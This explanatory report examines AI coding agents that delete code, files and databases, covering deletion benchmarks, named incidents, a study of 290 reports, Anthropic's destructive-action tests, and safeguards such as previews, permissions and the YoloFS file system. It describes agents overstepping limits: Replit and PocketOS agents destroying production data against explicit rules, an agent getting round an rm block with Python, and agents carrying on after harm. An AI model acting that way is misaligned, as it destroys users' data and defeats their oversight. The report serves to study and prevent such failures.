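The researchers then added a check to each of 34 tasks. The check failed if a particular piece of code was still there. They gave these tasks to four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models passed the original tests in 63.2% of 136 attempts, but passed both the original tests and the new check in only 41.9% of attempts. Each model's pass rate fell by between 17.6 and 23.5 percentage points.

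The researchers chose tasks in which much of the developer's patch consisted of deletions, and they didn't tell the models to remove that code. A patch that kept the code could still meet every requirement in the original report, so this drop doesn't mean that a third of the accepted repairs were faulty. Such a patch is hard to call a literal-interpretation error, because it gives the user the working program they asked for.

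A second test, CanItDelete, removed the ambiguity by describing in each request what to delete. It consists of 200 real edits in which the developer only deleted code. The researchers chose difficult cases with deletions in at least three separate places. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 79.0%, and the weakest scored 18.0%. In most failures, the model left in some of the code it was asked to delete.

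The models' main difficulty seems to be knowing where a deletion should begin and end. Explicitly telling them to delete the code without a workaround changed the success rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points in either direction, which suggests that they had not misunderstood the request. Giving them the exact lines helped all five models tested this way. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 80.5% of tasks, mostly because it now deleted too much or added code of its own.

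These results are compatible with Wynter's because the code was different. In Wynter's pull requests the feature was new, so an agent could delete the feature's whole file with little risk to the rest of the program. The SWE-bench tasks involve established code that other parts of the program may rely on, and putting a condition around that code is less likely to break an existing test than deleting it. In both settings, agents may be choosing the edit most likely to pass the check they expect, though neither study tested this.

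Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 examples of deletion to a small model's training data, making up 0.7% of the total. The model then left code behind on 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%, and its SWE-bench score rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. However, it deleted too much on 16.8% of CanItDelete tasks, up from 10.6%.

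## Agents that delete needed files while cleaning up

Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore a feature that an agent wrongly removes. Family photographs and company databases often have no earlier versions. An agent takes a *destructive action* when it deletes or overwrites data in a way that cannot be undone from within the task.

An agent asked to clean up a cluttered desktop would make a pure literal-interpretation error if it deleted everything there, including tax returns and half-written letters that the owner clearly wanted to keep. The best-known deletions of 2025 and 2026 had similar results but mostly different causes.

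### The family photographs

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork is an Anthropic product that reads, edits and creates files in folders the user opens to it. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that the product would ask before taking any significant action.

According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, which retells Davidov's posts, the agent asked him for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder holding 15 years of his wife's photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at more than 15,000 and quotes Davidov as saying that the agent had "tried renaming" the folder.

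The agent had deleted the photographs with a typed command that bypasses the Trash. iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already copied the deletion. Nobody had set up the Mac's backup program, and recovery software found nothing on the disk. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and tens of thousands of files began to download.

Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder", which was actually the existing photo folder. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

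If that explanation is right, the deletion resulted from a mistake about the files. The mistake may have arisen because Macs normally don't distinguish capital from lowercase letters in file names. A script that treated "Photos" and "photos" as two folders, one of them new and empty, would be handling a single full one. This is a guess, since Davidov didn't publish the script. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged, and nearly everything known about the deletion comes from his posts.

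The agent could easily have checked whether the folder was empty by listing its contents, which would have shown the photographs. It could also have used `rmdir`, which would have removed the folder just as well if it was empty and reported an error if it was not.

No reading of the request covers what happened, because Davidov had given permission to delete temporary Office files and nothing else.

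### The duplicates at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught more than 100,000 people, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He manages its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file* that lists what it has created. The command `terraform destroy` removes everything on that list.

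The fullest account of what went wrong on 26 February 2026 comes from Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*:

1. He wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform set-up anyway, to save perhaps $5–10 a month.
2. He had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped it.
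3. He told Claude Code to work out which resources were new and to delete only those. It began removing them through AWS's own command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file listed the whole course platform, and Grigorev didn't notice the change.
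5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, since this would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

The command removed the network, the servers, the database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

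Grigorev asked the agent to delete the duplicates and leave everything else alone, so destroying the platform doesn't fit the wording of his request. The agent's plan would have made sense a little earlier, when the state file listed only the new resources, but the agent had changed what the file listed before it ran the command.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but deleting the real platform also required the old state file. The agent had enough information to discover that the real platform would be deleted. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation.

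### A folder named "~"

A *shell* is the program that runs typed commands. Before running a command, it replaces certain symbols with what they stand for. A tilde (`~`) at the start of a name stands for the user's home folder, which usually contains all their documents and settings.

In November 2025, a user reported on Claude Code's issue tracker that the agent had deleted his home folder. According to a reconstruction by Docker, a company that sells isolated environments for agents, Claude Code had earlier created a folder named "~". This can happen because many programs, unlike the shell, treat the tilde as an ordinary character. When the agent later tried to remove that folder, it left out the quotation marks around the name, so the shell interpreted the tilde as the user's home folder.

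| Command | What it deletes |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | The user's home folder |
| `rm -rf "~"` | A folder named "~" in the current folder |
| `rm -rf ./~` | The same folder named "~" |

The agent was right to want the stray folder deleted, but it wrote the command incorrectly. It meant the tilde as a literal character, and the shell expanded it to the path of the home directory, as it normally does.

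About ten days later, another user lost most of the files on his Mac to a similar command with a different cause. He had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis from the log, which showed the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders. The last is the home folder, and this time there was no folder named "~" to explain why the command included it.

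Nobody had told the agent in the Mac case to delete a home folder, so Docker is wrong to describe it as "doing exactly what it was told". Docker later concedes that the reason for the extra item is unknown. Other reports contain even less detail. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd (2025) reports losing personal documents and having no backup, but can say only that the AI seemed to have suggested or injected the command.

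### The Codex deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no isolation and no automatic review. He said the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

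`$HOME` is a variable that holds the location of the home folder, and many programs look there for their settings. Pointing it at an empty folder for a while is a sensible precaution, because a program under test then can't touch the real settings. The trouble comes when the agent tidies up. Sottiaux didn't go into the mechanics, but this is one way it could happen:

1. The agent runs a test with `$HOME` set to a temporary folder.
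2. The new setting applies only to that command, so `$HOME` goes back to the real home folder.
3. The agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to remove the temporary folder.

The shell replaces a variable even inside double quotes, so quoting it doesn't help here. Giving the temporary folder its own variable, such as `$TEST_DIR`, would avoid the problem.

Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake" by the model. His company has an interest in that description, and he gave no count beyond "a handful of reports". But he identified the specific settings and variable involved, and such a mistake explains the deletions better than any interpretation of a user's request.

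### Seven deletions compared

Three other famous cases are also not literal-interpretation errors. In July 2025, a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI to reorganise some files. The agent tried to create a new folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's intended name, so each file the agent moved overwrote the previous one.

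The same month, a Replit agent deleted a business owner's live production database, which his customers' data depended on. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing.

PocketOS, a software company, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, lifeof_jer, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting company Railway. The agent had acted on a guess, and afterwards it listed the safety rules it had broken. Such a confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but anyone with the log can compare the action with the rules.

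| Case | What the user lost | Why it isn't a literal reading | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Family photographs | Permission covered only temporary Office files | False belief that a folder was empty |
| DataTalks.Club | Course platform and its backups | The request was to delete only the duplicates | False belief about the state file |
| Folder named "~" | Home folder | The agent meant to delete a different folder | Slip in writing a command |
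| Codex with GPT-5.6 | Home folders | The agent meant to delete a temporary folder | Slip in using a variable |
| Gemini CLI | Files it was moving | The request was to move files, not overwrite them | False belief that a folder existed |
| Replit | Production database | The user had forbidden changes | Disobedience |
| PocketOS | Production database and backups | Stated rules forbade the action | Disobedience, after a guess |

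The last column gives the best explanations available, which are not established facts. The explanation for the photographs, for example, comes from the agent itself.

### What 290 reports show

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Claude Code had the most reports (97), followed by Codex (61) and Cursor (37). These counts depend partly on how many people use each agent and where they complain, so they don't show which agent is safest.

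Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaks of secrets such as passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

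The researchers also sorted the causes, and one report can have several. The *harness* is the software around the model that carries out its commands, such as Claude Code or Codex.

| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| Model | Went beyond the scope of the task | 50 |
| Model | Ignored an instruction | 38 |
| Model | Lost an instruction when a long session was condensed | 28 |
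| Model | Used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| Model | Obeyed planted text | 21 |
| Harness | Safeguard failed or was easy to get around | 147 |
| Harness | Access rules too strict or too loose for the task | 130 |
| User | Let the agent act without approval | 80 |
| User | Approved a request that didn't show its effect | 31 |

None of these categories isolates literal readings. The researchers also excluded every report in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. That is reasonable for a study of misuse, but it may have removed some of the best examples of literal interpretation, such as an agent that deletes a user's archive when asked to "delete the old files."

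Several clean-up cases in the collection resemble the photographs and DataTalks.Club cases. In one, Cowork copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty because iCloud had kept the contents online and left only placeholders on the computer. The user lost 110 documents. In another, Claude Code tried to empty a build folder, but its shell was in the main project folder after the user interrupted it, so the command ran there.

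Two entries come closer to literal interpretation. In one, Codex discarded a user's unrelated, unsaved changes to make a pull request "clean". In the other, Claude repeatedly took ambiguous feedback as an instruction to delete parts of a document. The study describes each in a single line and doesn't quote the user, so readers cannot tell whether the agent's interpretation was defensible.

Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. The sample consists of public complaints, so it can't show how often an ordinary session ends in a deletion. It also somewhat overstates the harness's share, since many of the 83 weakness reports are about faulty permission settings and involve no lost files.

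### Testing models for destructive actions

Developers can measure how often models act destructively by giving them all the same situations. Anthropic built two such tests for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

In the first test, the model takes over a task partway through. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no human is available. The model passes if it investigates and takes careful steps. It fails if it disrupts other users or services, or if it gives up without looking for a safe alternative. If only disruption counted as failure, a model that refused every task would never fail. Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5%, a large improvement on earlier Claude models.

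The second test started from real Claude Code sessions inside Anthropic in which a model had deleted files, killed running jobs or forced changes without permission. The researchers cut each session just before the destructive step and asked Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 for the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, by a margin that depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even though a model had done so at the same point in the original session, so an agent that deletes a file in one run may leave it alone in the next.

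Neither test provides much evidence about errors like the one with the tilde. In the first, another language model made up the results of each command, so there was no real shell to expand a symbol and no real disk to ignore differences in capitalization. The second test examined one action at a time without following its consequences.

Two months later, Anthropic reported that the model behind Claude Fable 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The model did slightly worse overall in alignment tests than Mythos Preview. Measurements of its internal activity suggested that it recognised these actions as wrong while taking them. This points to a different fault from the one in the photograph case, because an agent that believes a folder is empty has no reason to think deleting it is wrong. The September card for Fable 5.1 reported some progress on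 this kind of fault, as the newer model ignored explicit constraints less often.

### Asking first

The most obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask before deleting anything, which works when the question reveals the mistake. "Delete the folder *photos*, which contains 15,000 files?" would probably have saved the Davidovs' pictures. Instead, the agent asked Davidov about temporary Office files, and he gave a sensible answer.

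Most harnesses show the user a command and leave them to work out what it will do. Someone who knows the shell would reject `rm -rf ~`, but many users wouldn't, and even an expert can't tell what a script does from its name. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Codex displayed only the first of several chained commands.

Asking also takes up the user's attention. If an agent asks about each of the 200 commands it runs in a day, and one command in 10,000 is disastrous, its user will see about one dangerous request every 50 working days, among 10,000 requests. At five seconds each, those requests take nearly 14 hours to read. Almost all of them are harmless, and a person who has approved thousands of harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Rare offensive messages pose the same problem. If the agent asked only before deleting something outside the project,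 perhaps twice a day, the user would see about 100 requests in the same period and could read them all in under ten minutes.

Asking users for approval too often can leave them less safe than asking a few good questions, because many people switch off constant requests. Some users in the 80 reports of automatic approval had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. One Claude user had not switched them off, but approved the deletion of configuration files every time without reading the prompts.

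### Limiting what the agent can reach

Narrow permissions protect against slips, false beliefs and disobedience because they don't depend on the agent understanding anything. An agent without access to the home folder can't delete it, whatever command it runs. Docker's product runs the agent in a separate virtual machine that contains only the project. The Codex deletions mostly happened to people who had turned this kind of protection off.

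Limits on deletion have to apply to the files rather than to specific commands, because there is nearly always another way to write the same operation. Codex blocked the `rm` command even in its full-access mode, but in one report the agent got around the block by deleting files with Python.

Permissions also can't protect files or resources that the agent needs access to for its task. Cowork restricts the agent to folders the user has chosen, but the photographs were among the files Davidov wanted organised. A stricter rule could have let the agent move and rename files without deleting any. At DataTalks.Club, the agent needed permission to delete some resources in the same account as the live platform. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and production, which would keep a similar clean-up from reaching the production database.

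### Showing the effect in advance

A preview lists the changes an agent is about to make. It is the safeguard best suited to errors caused by an agent's false beliefs, because the list comes from the actual files or servers rather than from what the agent believes about them. A reader who knows the purpose of the request would also catch a genuine literal-interpretation error.

Grigorev noticed the first mistake because Terraform's preview listed far too many new resources. An hour later, the agent ran the destroy command, and he didn't review a list of what it would delete. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. An agent can help prepare a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself.

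A preview is less useful when the list is very long or the reader doesn't recognise the names. It also can't show the effect of a program whose behaviour is unknown until it runs.

### Making deletion reversible

The last approach is to let the agent delete things and make sure that somebody can bring them back. Zhong and colleagues built a file system for this, called YoloFS after "YOLO mode", the nickname for letting an agent run without approval. It works like this:

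1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original untouched.
2. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and saves a snapshot that the agent can return to.
3. If a command tries to reach a protected place, such as the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file or folder.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

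The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check the code deleted some of it. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed ten of the 11 without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them as normal. One deployment script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original. The agent took this to be part of deployment. The user could still recover the original, but only if they noticed the problem in the final review, and the experiment didn't test whether real users would.

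A second experiment measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or listing a folder:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission requests without lowering its success rate. Codex did just as well on both measures by running commands in a restricted environment and asking only when a command needed to leave it. That restriction doesn't protect files inside the project, but YoloFS can restore them. A program approved every request in this experiment, so the figures measure how often a user has to respond, not how well the user responds.

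YoloFS protects files on a Linux computer, so it could have restored a deleted home folder. It wouldn't have helped DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, where the agent sent a command to another company's servers. Those servers need their own protection. Grigorev has turned on AWS's deletion protection and now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, because the original backups were deleted with the database. Every night, an automatic process also restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it, so he will know if the backups stop working.

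Reversible deletion requires less foresight than the other remedies because it works even when nobody has predicted the kind of fault. Its main limit is that the recovery period can end before the user notices the loss. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users discovered the harm, about a tenth of users discovered it only later, and iCloud's 30-day recovery period would not have helped someone who opened the photo folder once a year. Reversible deletion also can't undo the leak of a password.

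### Was the user or the infrastructure at fault?

Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, assuming that his backups would survive, and making the database too easy to delete. Tom's Hardware also blames improper supervision, and notes that Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure. The criticism is partly fair, because he could have stopped the last command. But he had given a clear instruction, and the agent had told him that it was deleting the duplicates.

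The PocketOS founder blames "systemic failures" at two vendors, and Docker blames the practice of running agents with all of the user's permissions. Docker has a commercial interest here, but the general point is sound. A hosting service that lets one request destroy a database and its backups turns a small error into a very large one. These weaknesses don't explain why PocketOS's agent sent the request, though, and the agent would still have broken its rules if all the data had been recoverable.

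Anthropic's launch announcement for Cowork warned users that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misinterpret their instructions. It advised users to give "very clear guidance" about such actions. Clear guidance can help prevent literal-interpretation errors, but it wouldn't have helped in either of the clean-up cases. Davidov had approved deleting one kind of file, and Grigorev had limited the deletion to new duplicates. More careful wording doesn't correct an agent's mistaken belief that a folder is empty.

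Davidov's request also seems reasonable, since Anthropic presents organising a desktop as a standard use of Cowork and its instructions tell the user to grant access to the desktop when prompted. The family was responsible for keeping a backup, and not having one nearly made the loss permanent.
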